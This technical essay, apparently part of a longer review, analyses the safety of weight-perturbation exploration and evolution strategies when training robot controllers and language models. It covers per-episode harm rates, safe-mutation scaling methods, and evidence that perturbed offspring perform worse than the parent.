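Weight perturbation has a longer record on hardware than these neural-network experiments suggest, mostly with controllers that have few adjustable numbers. In *Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Kohl and Stone (2004) tuned the walk of the Sony Aibo, a small robot dog. They started from a walk that engineers had described with a set of parameters, and the learner searched for the settings that made the dogs fastest. They had no simulator, according to their slides for *Machine Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion*. After about three hours on the physical robots, the dogs had the fastest walk known for an Aibo, and people had intervened only to change the batteries. The hand-tuned walks of three competing teams in 2003 had reached between 230 and 254 millimetres a second.

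Much of the experiment's safety probably came from the built-in walk. Changing its parameters gives a longer, faster or clumsier walk, whereas changing thousands of weights in a network can give almost any movement. The Aibo is also small and close to the ground, so a stumble does little damage. The experiment is good evidence for perturbing the parameters of a structured controller on a robot that can stumble safely, but much weaker evidence for perturbing a large network on a machine that can injure someone.

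Recent advice from people who train robots hasn't changed much. *Exploration in Continuous Control RL* (Raffin, 2026), presented at a robotics workshop in June, describes independent action noise as effective in simulation but shaky and dangerous for real robots. Raffin describes weight noise as smooth and useful when rewards are rare, but hard to scale up, and says it doesn't use the reward at each step. One of his weight-noise examples perturbs only two numbers, the gains of a standard feedback controller.

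He also presented a newer direction, guided exploration, in which human demonstrations steer the learner and the size of the noise depends on how uncertain the system is. His example is a 2025 paper by Padalkar and colleagues that combines learning with constrained movement primitives, which are movement templates with a few adjustable parts. As with the Aibo's walk, someone first limits the movements the robot can make, so the choice between action noise and weight noise matters less.

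### Every trial adds risk

The noise determines the probability p that an episode causes harm, and the learning method largely determines the number of episodes M that the machine has to run. Keeping p below R/M is enough to keep the chance of any harm during training below a limit R.

Even small learning problems use up that allowance quickly. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues, 2018) reports that most such algorithms need thousands of episodes. In its example of an easy search, a hand-designed policy for gaining control of a ball had only four parameters but still took 672 trials. At a harm rate of 0.1%, there is a 49% chance of at least one harmful episode in 672 trials. Keeping that chance below 1% requires a harm rate below about one in 67,000, or below one in 576,000 for the quadruped's 5,760 episodes.

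Nobody can establish such rates by testing on the machine. To show with 95% confidence that a harm rate is below one in 67,000, an operator needs about 200,000 episodes without harm, which is 300 times as many as the learning took. So either the damage from a failure must be tolerable, or the operator needs an argument about the system that doesn't rest on counting trials.

A learner that needs fewer trials is therefore safer, other things being equal. Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2020), in *Exploration in Action Space*, give a rule for which kind of noise that will be. Let d be the number of weights that the task requires and k the number of action components. Action noise is preferable if

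d > k·T,

and weight perturbation is preferable if d is smaller. The reasoning is that action noise searches over k numbers at each of T steps, while weight noise searches over d numbers once. An action-noise learner can search the larger space and still avoid any dependence on d, because it knows how each weight affects the action and can calculate the weight changes from the better actions. An ES doesn't use that knowledge.

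The neck has k = 4 and T = 150 (five seconds at 30 steps a second), so k·T is 600. Raffin and colleagues gave its policy 36 inputs, made up of the current readings, the previous readings and the last action. A linear policy would therefore have 144 weights, which favours weight perturbation, while a network with two hidden layers of 256 units would have about 76,000, which favours action noise. However, the number of weights is only an upper limit, because the rule refers to the complexity that the task requires, which may be far lower.

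Vemula and colleagues derived the rule for linear policies, a fixed starting state and a system without randomness. They tested it on a simulated control problem with d = 100 and k = 1, where weight perturbation should start to need fewer samples than action noise at about 100 steps. Action noise consistently needed fewer samples up to 40 steps, and weight perturbation needed fewer only at 160. The rule gave the right order of magnitude, but it isn't a reliable guide when d is close to k·T.

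The same researchers' *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* gives fuller bounds. To bring the squared slope of the score below ε, weight perturbation needs at most on the order of d²/ε³ samples and action noise at most on the order of k²T⁴/ε⁴. Ignoring ε, the two bounds are equal at d = k·T², which favours weight perturbation much more than the simpler rule does. But the bounds omit constant factors, and a learner may need far fewer samples than these upper limits. In the 100-weight test, this formula would have put the switch to weight perturbation at about 10 steps, but the actual switch came much later.

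The algorithm behind the second bound could make action noise safer. In each episode, it adds noise to one randomly chosen action and otherwise runs the unperturbed policy. On the path beside a drop, this would reduce the harm rate of action noise from 63% to 0.1%, the same as for weight perturbation. But each episode then tests only one action, so learning may take many more episodes. In simulations of two robots with linear policies, the method did better than weight perturbation over short horizons but fell well behind as the horizon grew towards 200 steps. To compare total harm, an operator would have to multiply each method's harm rate per episode by the number of episodes it needs, since a 600-fold reduction in the rate can outweigh a large increase in episodes.

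The choice of learner also matters, apart from the noise. In the Atari comparison by Plappert and colleagues, both learners used weight noise, but an ES used 25 times as many frames as a value-based learner and still did worse on 15 of 21 games. The difference therefore came mainly from the value-based learner's use of every step to estimate how much reward will follow each action. If the same ratio held on a robot, and each minute of operation carried the same risk, the ES would cause 25 times as much harm. An ES usually gets the data it needs by running many copies in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of trials.

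The value-based learner explored in two ways that would be dangerous on hardware. It began with 50,000 steps of random actions to fill its memory, and throughout training it took a random action 1% of the time in case a perturbed policy got stuck. Anyone adapting the method to a robot would have to replace the random start with demonstrations or records from a trusted controller. An ES has one advantage here, because it changes the parent only once per generation and so produces fewer new policies to check before they run.

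### What speaks for each choice

People tend to overlook the option of adding very little noise. In most of the continuous control tasks that Plappert and colleagues tried, the learner found good policies without any noise because the score rewarded progress at every step, though learning without noise gave lower returns on Ant and Hopper. If a decent controller already exists and the score is informative, it makes sense to start with very little noise and add more only when learning stalls.

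Weight perturbation is the natural choice for a controller with a few parameters that an engineer understands, such as feedback gains or gait settings. The search is short, the motion is smooth, and the operator can repeat any trial exactly. The engineer may also be able to work out beforehand which gains would make the machine unstable and exclude them. With so few parameters, an evolution strategy is a reasonable learner, provided that the machine can survive an occasional bad offspring or that a reliable safeguard stops the trial.

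The case for action noise is stronger for a large network. The search doesn't get harder as the number of weights grows, algorithms that learn from every step need fewer episodes, and the operator can limit each disturbance directly. Its drawbacks are wear on the machine and, in long episodes, the risk that accumulates at each step. If wear is the problem, a filter or gSDE with a short resampling interval is a better first remedy than perturbing all the weights. The interval should be short enough that an unstable draw can't carry the machine past a limit before the next draw.

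Rare rewards are the best reason to use weight noise with a large network. In two simulated tasks where the score stayed at zero until the system had nearly succeeded, Plappert and colleagues found that only systems using weight noise ever reached a reward. In such tasks, the learner should use every step, and the size of the noise should depend on how much it changes the actions, as it did in their experiments.

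Using an ES to perturb a large network directly on an expensive machine is the hardest choice to defend, because it requires the most trials and uses the kind of noise whose failures are the most extreme. The ES should run in a simulator, and only the finished policy, or a small set of parameters that still need tuning, should go to the real machine.

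## Setting the size of a weight perturbation by the change in actions

An engineer can choose σ_a from a motor's data sheet because it is a force or a torque, but σ_w has no such physical meaning. On the cart, the weight on the pole's angle is in newtons per radian and the weight on the cart's position is in newtons per metre, so using the same σ_w for both doesn't perturb them comparably. In a neural network, the weights are even less directly related to the machine's physical quantities.

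The same weight noise can change the actions of two policies by very different amounts, even if the policies behave identically without noise. Consider a network with one hidden unit that passes positive signals on unchanged and blocks negative ones. Its incoming and outgoing weights are both 1. Changing them to 10 and 0.1 leaves the output the same for every input. But at an input of 1, perturbing both weights with σ_w = 0.1 typically changes the output by 0.14 in the original network and by 1.0 in the altered one.

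The best value also varies between tasks. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients*, tried six values of σ_w on each of several tasks. Two of the tasks used nearly identical networks and the same maze, seen from above in one task and from inside in the other. The best σ_w was 0.1 for one and 0.005 for the other. Within a network, a change near the input usually affects the output more because it passes through all the later layers.

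Sensitivity can also change during training. Plappert and colleagues expect weights to become more sensitive to noise as learning progresses. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) found something similar in language models learning Sudoku and arithmetic puzzles. At the start, larger perturbations hardly changed the average reward, but after 100 iterations they consistently lowered it. An operator therefore can't assume that a σ_w tested on the first day will remain suitable.

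### A target for the change in actions

Plappert and colleagues set σ_w indirectly. The operator chooses how much the actions should typically change, and a simple rule adjusts σ_w to match:

1. Draw a perturbation ε with the current σ_w.
2. Compute the actions of the parent and the perturbed policy on a batch of stored states, and measure the distance d between them.
3. If d is at most a threshold δ, multiply σ_w by a factor α slightly above 1. Otherwise, divide it by α.

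This α is unrelated to the step size in the evolution strategy's update. For continuous actions, such as forces, the distance is

d = √[ (1/k) · Σ_j mean over x of (π_θ(x)_j − π_(θ+ε)(x)_j)² ],

where k is the number of action components and j runs over them. It is the root-mean-square difference between the two policies' actions. Ordinary action noise with standard deviation σ_a gives d = σ_a, so setting δ = σ_a makes the two kinds of noise equally large on the stored states. Plappert and colleagues used 0.2 for most tasks and 0.6 where rewards were rare.

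A live service that picks one of several options has no forces to compare. Comparing the network's raw ratings would be misleading, because adding the same constant to every rating changes none of the choices. Plappert and colleagues therefore turn the ratings into probabilities and use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. To match a policy that picks at random among m options with probability q, they set the threshold δ = −log(1 − q + q/m). With q = 0.1 and four options, δ is about 0.078.

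We can apply the rule to the controller u = −0.6x from the earlier feedback example. Suppose its stored states have a root-mean-square size of 0.25, so a perturbation ε gives d = 0.25|ε|. The target is δ = 0.05, and we set α to 1.1 to make the steps visible.

| Round | σ_w | Draw ε | Distance d | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | +0.12 | 0.030 | raise |
| 2 | 0.220 | −0.26 | 0.065 | lower |
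| 3 | 0.200 | +0.06 | 0.015 | raise |
| 4 | 0.220 | −0.15 | 0.038 | raise |
| 5 | 0.242 | +0.31 | 0.078 | lower |

σ_w keeps drifting upwards until raising and lowering are equally common, which happens at about 0.30. At that point, half of all draws exceed δ. The threshold is therefore a typical value and not a limit. In a large network, d usually varies less from draw to draw, so most offspring will be close to δ, but about half of them will still be above it.

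The rule also reacts slowly. Plappert and colleagues use α = 1.01, so halving σ_w takes 70 reductions in a row. They adjusted σ_w every 50 steps in their Atari experiments. At that rate, halving it on the cart would take 70 seconds, or seven full episodes with perturbations that are too large.

*Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related difficulty in applying the rule to language models that learn from problems with checkable answers. The rule measures the distance on one batch of problems and corrects the noise only for the next, so noise suited to hard problems may be applied to easy ones. A robot whose load or floor surface changes between episodes would have the same difficulty.

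Plappert and colleagues avoid the delay for TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, by adjusting each noise draw separately. They reshape the draw according to how strongly the policy responds in each direction, then shorten it until the average KL divergence is within the limit. Every perturbed policy therefore meets the limit before it runs, though the limit still applies to an average over states.

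A single σ_w can't suit layers with very different sensitivities. Plappert and colleagues use layer normalisation to deal with this, shifting and rescaling the signals within a layer to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying all the weights into a layer by ten then has no effect on later layers, and the same σ_w can work throughout the network. But a given σ_w still doesn't have a fixed effect, because the same noise affects a layer less once its weights have grown.

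Robotics researchers still use the rule. *Hierarchical Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Autonomous Maze Navigation of Mobile Robots* (2025) applies it to both its high-level and its low-level policy network.

### Safe mutations

Lehman and colleagues use the same idea in an evolutionary algorithm, where researchers call a weight perturbation a mutation. While the parent runs its episode, the algorithm saves a sample of I states x_1, …, x_I and the parent's outputs. The divergence of a perturbation is then

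D(ε) = (1/I) · Σ_i Σ_j (π_θ(x_i)_j − π_(θ+ε)(x_i)_j)².

On the same states, this equals k·d², so it contains the same information as Plappert and colleagues' distance. But Lehman and colleagues use it to adjust each offspring before it runs. They call the results safe mutations and propose two ways to produce them.

Safe mutation through rescaling (SM-R) draws a random direction in weight space and then searches for the step length that gives a chosen divergence. Testing each step length requires computing the network's outputs on the saved states, but no further trials on the machine. The method also works for policies that have no usable gradients. However, it scales the changes to all the weights by the same factor, so a few sensitive weights can account for all of the chosen divergence.

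Safe mutation through gradients (SM-G) scales each weight's perturbation separately. The gradient of an output with respect to a weight gives the approximate change in that output per unit change in the weight. SM-G uses these gradients to compute a sensitivity s for each weight, then divides that weight's perturbation by s. The method has three variants.

The absolute variant, SM-G-ABS, averages the size of the gradient over the saved states and combines the outputs:

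s_ABS = √[ Σ_j ( (1/I) · Σ_i |∂π_θ(x_i)_j/∂w| )² ].

This needs a separate gradient calculation for every saved state, which is slow for large networks. The summed variant, SM-G-SUM, is much cheaper because it adds up the gradients with their signs:

s_SUM = √[ Σ_j ( Σ_i ∂π_θ(x_i)_j/∂w )² ].

The price is that positive and negative gradients can cancel, which Lehman and colleagues call washout. The second-order variant, SM-G-SO, uses the divergence itself. D is zero without a perturbation and can only grow from there, so its slope at that point is zero and only its curvature is informative. With H as the table of second derivatives of D, the sensitivities are

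s_SO = √|Hε|,

taken weight by weight. The method never computes the whole of H, only its product with the perturbation, which costs one extra gradient pass.

Using these methods with an ES requires changing the update. The absolute and summed variants keep the perturbations Gaussian, with a standard deviation of σ_w/s for each weight, so the update can use that value in place of σ_w. The other two methods adjust each draw by an amount that depends on the draw, so the offspring are no longer Gaussian and the standard update is not exact.

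### A policy with two weights

Lehman and colleagues illustrate the differences with a model that has two weights and two outputs:

y_0 = 100·w_0·x_0 and y_1 = 0.1·w_1·x_1.

The same weight change affects the first output a thousand times more than the second. Suppose the saved inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the raw perturbation is (0.02, −0.03). These are the adjusted perturbations and their effects at the input (1, 1).

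| Method | Change in w_0 | Change in w_1 | Change in y_0 | Change in y_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.02 | −0.03 | 2 | −0.003 |
| SM-R, target D = 0.25 | 0.005 | −0.0075 | 0.5 | −0.00075 |
| SM-G-ABS | 0.0002 | −0.3 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| SM-G-SO | 0.001 | −1.22 | 0.1 | −0.12 |

Rescaling keeps the total change within the target, but almost all of that change is in y_0, so the search provides very little information about w_1. The two gradient methods change both outputs by similar amounts. The overall size of these changes depends on σ_w, which the operator still has to choose.

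The summed variant fails here because the gradients of y_0 with respect to w_0 are +100 and −100, so their sum is zero and the formula divides by zero. If the second input is (−0.9, −0.9) instead, the sum is 10, and the change in w_0 is about ten times as large as with the absolute variant.

This matters for machines that balance. For a linear policy, the gradient of the action with respect to each weight is the corresponding state reading. If a cart spends equal time left and right of centre, its readings cancel when summed. The summed variant would then underestimate how sensitive the actions are to the weights and make the perturbation too large, which is more dangerous than making it too small.

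Even the absolute variant doesn't keep the total change small by itself. It gives every weight a similar effect, so the combined effect grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights. One of the maze experiments below uses a network with 1,266 weights and σ_w = 0.005. For these settings, the estimate gives a total output change of about 0.18, which is not tiny when each output ranges from 0 to 1.

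### What the experiments tested

Lehman and colleagues tested the methods with a simple algorithm that copies and perturbs the winners of small tournaments. They compared each method with plain Gaussian noise as the control, and tuned each method's strength separately for most tasks.

In the recurrent parity task, a network receives four binary digits one at a time and outputs whether the number of ones is odd. The network has a memory and about 1,300 weights. Each method had 20 runs of up to 100,000 evaluations. All the gradient variants solved the task significantly faster than the control, which failed in three runs. Rescaling was significantly faster than the control only if the comparison included those failed runs.

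They then perturbed every solution 50 more times with each method and measured how much of its performance remained. Gradient-scaled perturbations preserved significantly more, whichever method had produced the solution. This is the most direct test of whether the mutations preserve what a network can do. But the tuned σ_w was 0.05 for the control and 0.001 for the gradient variants. Unless the test matched the methods by total change in output, some of the advantage may come from smaller changes in output rather than from better scaling across the weights.

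The next task was a simulated wheeled robot in a maze, controlled by a network with 16 hidden layers. Only the absolute variant solved it in all 20 runs. Its lead was statistically significant after 60,000 evaluations but not after all 100,000. The second-order variant was significantly faster than the control, the summed variant was no better than the control, and rescaling did worse than the other methods. The score depended only on the robot's final distance from the goal, so it didn't penalise hitting walls on the way.

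A further experiment used the same maze with networks of 32, 64 and 101 layers and up to about a million weights. At every depth, the summed variant solved the maze in significantly more of its 20 runs than the second-order variant or the control, although all methods did worse as depth increased. This reversed the earlier order of the methods, and Lehman and colleagues say it is unclear what makes one method suit a task better than another.

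In the two image-based mazes, where the network needs memory to tell similar junctions apart, the summed and second-order variants again beat the control. For these networks, the gradient calculation follows each weight's effect through the memory over time. Both variants used σ_w = 0.01 in both mazes, whereas the control's best values differed by a factor of 20 between the mazes. This suggests scaling by sensitivity can make σ_w easier to transfer between tasks. Across all the tasks, however, the best σ_w for the summed variant still ranged from 0.001 to 0.1.

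These are good results for learning in deep networks. None of the experiments counted collisions, damage or any other constraint violation.

### What "safe" leaves out

In these methods, "safe" means that an offspring responds much as its parent did to inputs the parent has already encountered. Lehman himself later pointed out, in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019), that a mutation of a safe controller need not be safe, and that small-change methods were not originally designed for safe exploration. Adapting them for that purpose assumes that larger changes in a policy are more likely to ruin it.

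Some evidence supports the assumption. *Proximal Distilled Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bodnar, Day and Lió, 2019) used the summed variant on a simulated four-legged robot and compared the states that parents and offspring visited. In one example, adding Gaussian noise to a fraction of the weights produced an offspring that behaved completely differently from its parent, with a KL divergence of 0.53 between the states they visited, and scored −187. With the scaled mutation, the divergence was 0.03 and the offspring scored 5,496, about 600 more than its parent. Over ten parents, most Gaussian offspring scored near or below zero, while the scaled ones often beat their parents. Scaling by output sensitivity therefore probably lowers the harm rate compared with unscaled noise of a typical size, but by an unknown amount.

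An average over states can hide a dangerous change in one of them. If d is 0.05 over 1,000 states, the offspring might act exactly like its parent in 999 of them and differ by 1.6 in the last, which could be the state where the robot has to brake. The average over action components has the same weakness. On the neck with four tendons, the whole change could fall on one tendon, which would then change by twice d.

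The saved states also come from past episodes, and an offspring can reach states that are not among them. In the worked adjustment, σ_w settled at about 0.30. At that setting, ε exceeds 0.5 in 4.6% of offspring, or about five in a generation of 100, and their controllers become unstable. Action noise with the same d, σ_a = 0.05, gives x a standard deviation of only 0.058, so it is very unlikely to reach a limit at |x| = 1, which is 17 standard deviations away.

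A parent that controls the system well makes this problem worse. If it keeps x closer to zero, so that the root-mean-square size of the stored states falls from 0.25 to 0.125, the same perturbation changes the recorded actions half as much. The rule then doubles σ_w to 0.59, and about a fifth of offspring are unstable. In Plappert and colleagues' scheme, states from perturbed episodes also enter the store, so runaways would eventually lower σ_w, but only after they had happened.

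Scaling each weight separately reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the earlier controller with a running total of past errors, a σ_w of 0.2 on the weight k made 41% of offspring unstable. Under action noise of 0.2, the running total is about four times as large as x, so the absolute variant would perturb k about a quarter as much as the other gain. If σ_w is 0.2 for that gain, it is about 0.05 for k, and k alone still makes about 16% of offspring unstable. The fourfold reduction is too small because the safety margin for k is ten times smaller than for the other gain.

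Plappert and colleagues' experiments include a harmless case of the same effect. On a simulated running robot, they matched weight noise and action noise by average change in action. Learners with action noise got stuck flipping the robot onto its back and wriggling forward, while those with weight noise escaped this behaviour. The same average change in action led to very different behaviour, which was useful in a simulator but could be dangerous on a real machine.

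Finally, the distance does not measure damage. Pushing one newton harder towards a wall counts the same as pushing one newton harder away from it. An offspring that brakes earlier than its parent may diverge a lot from it and be safer, while one that closely copies a reckless parent will also be reckless. Lehman argues that learning what is unsafe requires a model of the world that can identify catastrophes, labelled examples of every cause of danger, or an overseer who blocks unsafe actions, none of which the safe-mutation formulas use.

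### What newer methods limit

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 set the size of perturbations in other ways. Bai and colleagues avoid the adaptive rule's delay by generating two trial answers to each question with the unperturbed model. If the answers are similar and the model is confident, they increase the noise. This reduced training throughput by only about 8% compared with a fixed σ_w. But the method measures how much exploration seems useful, not how far the perturbed model departs from the original. A reliable machine controller is consistent and confident, so a similar rule would give it more noise.

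*Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) also works on language models but shapes the noise with a learned estimate of curvature. The core mutation rule in *TRON* (2026), a method for evolving networks, scales noise by the size of each weight and makes mutations less frequent as accuracy improves. Weight size is a poor substitute for sensitivity on a machine, because a large weight can affect the output much less than a small one.

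Other methods limit the learner's updates. *Signal-Adaptive Trust Regions for Gradient-Free Optimization of Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) limits the KL divergence between one search distribution and the next. Hirschowitz and Ramos note that an earlier trust-region version of ES limits the difference in actions between successive policies. These limits protect against a bad update, but an offspring can still be dangerous. Hirschowitz and Ramos bound the perturbation of every offspring, but they bound the change in its weights rather than in its actions.

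Liu, Fu and Ho (*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, 2026) come closest to protecting safe behaviour directly. They found that language models that evolve only for capability can lose their safe behaviour. They therefore identify the small part of the model that produces this behaviour, less than 2% of its internal features, and limit how much that part can change. A robot controller might have a comparable part that keeps the robot away from limits, but an operator would first have to find it and show that the rest of the network can't override it.

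### Checks that would reveal the gap

Without moving the system, the operator can compute each offspring's change in action on every stored state and look at the largest change as well as the average, separately for each motor. The stored states should include ones that the parent seldom visits, such as large displacements, positions near each limit and records of past emergencies. In the feedback example, using states with a root-mean-square size of 1 instead of 0.25 would settle σ_w at about 0.074, leaving instability 6.7 standard deviations away. Keeping the set of states fixed also prevents σ_w from rising merely because recent episodes were calm. States outside the set remain unchecked unless the operator has a worst-case limit on how fast the actions can change.

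The other checks need trial episodes, first in a simulator and then in short runs that someone can stop. The operator starts the offspring from a realistic displacement and recomputes d on the states it visits. For example, an offspring with ε = 0.6 has d = 0.15 on the parent's stored states. If it starts at x = 0.1 and the operator stops it just before |x| = 1, d on its own states is already 0.28. A rise like this is a warning that the parent's stored states don't represent the ones the offspring will visit.

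Bodnar and colleagues' comparison of visited states can serve the same purpose, as long as it includes the quantities in the safety constraints. For the robot beside the drop, it must include distance from the edge. A comparison over dozens of joint angles could miss a small sideways shift that puts the robot over the edge.

The most direct way to test whether limiting the divergence controls the risk is to record each offspring's divergence before its episode and its closest approach to every limit during the episode. Closest approach is more useful than a count of violations because every episode supplies a value, even when violations are rare. If offspring with a small divergence come as close to the limits as those with a large one, limiting the divergence isn't controlling the risk. The operator should also run the parent, because a small divergence doesn't make an offspring safe if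 the parent already runs close to a limit.

Lehman also suggests handing control to a known safe policy when a system meets unfamiliar circumstances. With output-based scaling, the safe policy should take over when an offspring reaches a state unlike any on which the operator measured its divergence, because the measurement doesn't apply there.

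## Why the perturbation size that learns best may not be the safest

Reducing the perturbation size σ_w keeps offspring close to the parent, which usually lowers the harm rate. It also shrinks the differences between the offspring's scores, and an evolution strategy (ES) learns only from those differences. Once they are small compared with the random variation in scores between episodes, the parent improves slowly or not at all. The parent may therefore learn fastest at a larger σ_w, even one where every offspring does worse than the parent.

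### Learning from offspring that are all worse

Suppose a policy has two weights, a and b, and its score is

100 − 10(a − 1)² − 10b².

The parent has a = 0 and b = 0, so it scores 90. Increasing a would raise its score, while b is already right. The ES runs four offspring.

| Change in a | Change in b | Score | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2 | 60 | +1 |
| +1 | −2 | 60 | +1 |
| −1 | +2 | 20 | −1 |
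| −1 | −2 | 20 | −1 |

The last column shows each score minus the mean, 40, divided by the standard deviation, 20. Recent ES work on language models uses these standardised scores instead of ranks. Weighting each perturbation by its standardised score and averaging gives +1 for a and 0 for b. With a step size of 0.5, the parent moves to a = 0.5 and scores 97.5, although all four offspring scored far below 90.

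This works because changing b lowers all four offspring's scores by the same amount, which cancels out when the ES compares them. The update doesn't use the parent's score, and it would be the same if every score were 1,000 points lower.

If the perturbations are ten times smaller, the offspring score 91.5 or 87.5. Half of them still beat the parent, but the gap between better and worse is only 4 points instead of 40. If luck adds an error with a standard deviation of 10 to each score, the comparison between the two pairs also has an error of 10. With a gap of 40, the update almost always changes *a* in the right direction. With a gap of 4, it changes *a* in the wrong direction about a third of the time, and making the comparison as reliable as before would take 100 times as many episodes.

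### What the offspring did on Sudoku and Countdown

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used ES to train all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion weights. Until recently, ES had seemed unsuited to networks that large. They used only 30 offspring per generation, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more on far smaller networks. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. ES raised the 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model from 31.2% to 66.8% correct, compared with 55.1% for PPO and at best 54.2% for GRPO, a common method for language models that compares several randomly sampled answers to the same question. GRPO's randomness is in the words it samples, so it is the counterpart of action noise here.

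In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey and colleagues examined the offspring during this kind of training. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B-Instruct for 500 generations on Countdown and, separately, on 4×4 Sudoku, with 30 offspring, σ_w = 0.001 and a step size of 0.0005. Every offspring answered the same 800 problems. The models always chose the most probable next word, so random word sampling did not affect the scores.

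At first, a substantial share of offspring beat the parent. Partway through training, that share fell to almost zero, while the parent kept improving. The same thing happened with another language model, OLMo 2 7B, on Sudoku. The effect was stronger when each offspring answered more problems, which made the scores less noisy.

To find out why, the team saved the parent every 100 generations and tested 300 perturbations of it at each of nine sizes, from σ_w = 0.0001 to 0.002. By the end of the Sudoku run, offspring at the training size of 0.001 scored several standard deviations below the parent, while some at the smallest sizes still scored above it.

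But the smaller sizes were worse for learning. Training runs with σ_w = 0.0001 and 0.00025 produced more offspring that beat the parent than runs with 0.001, but the parent improved much less. Sizes well above the best one also slowed learning.

A large perturbation can score badly and still be informative. When Dailey and colleagues scored the same 300 directions at different sizes, the correlations between sizes were mostly positive, so a direction that did relatively well at a large, damaging size tended to do relatively well at a small one too. In a separate run, the team used only the best of the 30 perturbations, shrunk to the length of a normal update. This still improved the parent, but less than when the ES averaged all 30.

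The same pattern appeared in a much smaller network, an image classifier with 60,000 weights that learned to recognise handwritten digits from a random start. Training used 16 offspring and σ_w = 0.04, and the offspring were worse than the parent for nearly all of it. The effect therefore doesn't require billions of weights or a pretrained model. But none of these networks controlled a machine, so we don't yet know how often it occurs in feedback loops.

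### The size that learns fastest

Dailey and colleagues explain the result with a model of the score near the parent. The score has a slope g, it curves downwards as the weights move away, and each measurement has a random error with standard deviation s. A table Q holds the curvatures, tr(Q) is their sum, and tr(Q²) is the sum of their squares. The parent's expected movement in the direction of improvement is then

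α·|g| / √( |g|² + (σ_w²/2)·tr(Q²) + s²/σ_w² ).

The error term s²/σ_w² shrinks as σ_w grows, while the curvature term grows. Their sum is smallest, and learning fastest, at

σ* = (2s²/tr(Q²))^(1/4).

The formula gives the perturbation size at which scores are most informative, but it does not require the offspring to perform well. On average, an offspring performs worse than the parent by (σ_w²/2)·tr(Q). The update also leaves some random changes in the parent, but averaging shrinks them, so they reduce its performance by only (α²/2N)·tr(Q). With the Sudoku settings, the offspring's shortfall is 120 times the parent's, so almost all the performance lost to exploration is lost by the policies that act during training.

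In this model, halving σ_w cuts the offspring's average shortfall to a quarter. It also weakens the signal, so the ES needs up to four times as many offspring, with a retuned step size, to get the same best improvement per generation. Whether this lowers total harm depends on how quickly the harm rate falls as σ_w shrinks.

Using a smaller perturbation with more offspring is a good trade when the parent has a comfortable margin of stability, but not when some weight has almost none. In the earlier feedback loop with one gain, halving σ_w from 0.2 to 0.1 moves the edge of instability from 2.5 to 5 standard deviations from the parent. The share of unstable offspring drops from 0.6% to about 3 in 10 million, so even four times as many offspring would produce about 5,000 times fewer runaways. In the controller with a running total, the weight k is so close to the edge that halving σ_w lowers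 the unstable share only from 41% to 31%, and four times as many offspring would produce three times as many runaways.

Reducing the noise in the scores also makes smaller perturbations usable. The best perturbation size σ* is proportional to the square root of the score noise s, so halving σ* requires cutting s to a quarter. Doing this by averaging repeated episodes takes 16 times as many episodes. Starting all offspring from the same set of states may lower s at no extra risk, if those states still include realistic displacements.

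### What the parent's learning curve hides

Sudoku and Countdown were offline tasks scored for correctness, so a wrong answer harmed nobody. On a machine, a low score isn't necessarily harmful either, since an offspring might score lower because it walks more slowly or because it falls over. The share of offspring that beat the parent doesn't distinguish these cases or show how far the others fell short. If the offspring's scores lie close together, a gap of several standard deviations could be only a few percentage points.

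In live training, though, the offspring are the policies that act. In the Sudoku run, the 30 offspring in each generation answered a total of 24,000 problems, or 12 million over 500 generations. The learning curve shows the performance of the parent, which gave none of those answers. If the problems had been requests to a live service, customers would have received answers only from perturbed models that were mostly worse than the parent. Similarly, a robot's parent policy could improve from week to week while its offspring fall at least as often as before.

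The safest response is to score the offspring offline, in a simulator or on recorded requests, and let only the parent act. The ES loses little by this, since it uses the offspring's relative scores and doesn't need any one of them to perform well. The simulator has to rank the perturbations roughly correctly, which is easier than predicting each one's exact behavior on the real machine. The parent still needs a check before it runs. If the policy can use tools, the simulator must also isolate it from outside systems, whatever kind of noise the learner uses.

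If the offspring have to run on the real system, the operator should log their results separately from the parent's. It is useful to record the mean and worst offspring scores, the number of constraint violations and the share of offspring that beat the parent. Dailey and colleagues measured that share by also evaluating the parent once per generation. Qiu and colleagues store only the random seed for each perturbation, which is enough to recreate it exactly, so even a model with billions of weights needs very little storage per offspring. Logging doesn't prevent harm by itself, but it can trigger a stop when the parent's curve would not.

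The remaining option is to accept slower learning and use a smaller σ_w. It need not be small at the start, since the language models tolerated large perturbations better early in training than later. An operator could reduce σ_w as the offspring score further below the parent. This is an inference from the score measurements. On a machine, the operator should base the final choice of σ_w on the violation count, since a parent can be near a physical limit from the start.

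### How far tolerance to perturbation reassures

An ES maximises the average score over its search distribution, so it favours parents whose perturbed copies also do well. The main test of this preference, *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, used a simulated humanoid controlled by a network of about 167,000 weights. It compared ten policies from each of three methods: an ES trained with σ_w = 0.02, a genetic algorithm, and TRPO without weight noise. All of the policies scored about 6,000. The study made 1,000 randomly perturbed copies of each policy and ran each copy 100 times. It measured tolerance as the median copy's score divided by the original's. At σ_w = 0.02, this ratio was significantly higher for the ES policies than for the others.

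This is good evidence that an ES finds more tolerant weights, but weak evidence of safety. The median doesn't measure how the worst copies perform, and 40% of all copies could fall over without changing it. Rare disasters also barely change the average that the ES maximises. In the one-gain example, 0.6% of offspring run away, and if they all scored zero, the average would drop by only about 0.6%. The greater tolerance is consistent with the Sudoku result, because an ES parent can tolerate noise better than a policy from another method and still outperform all its offspring.

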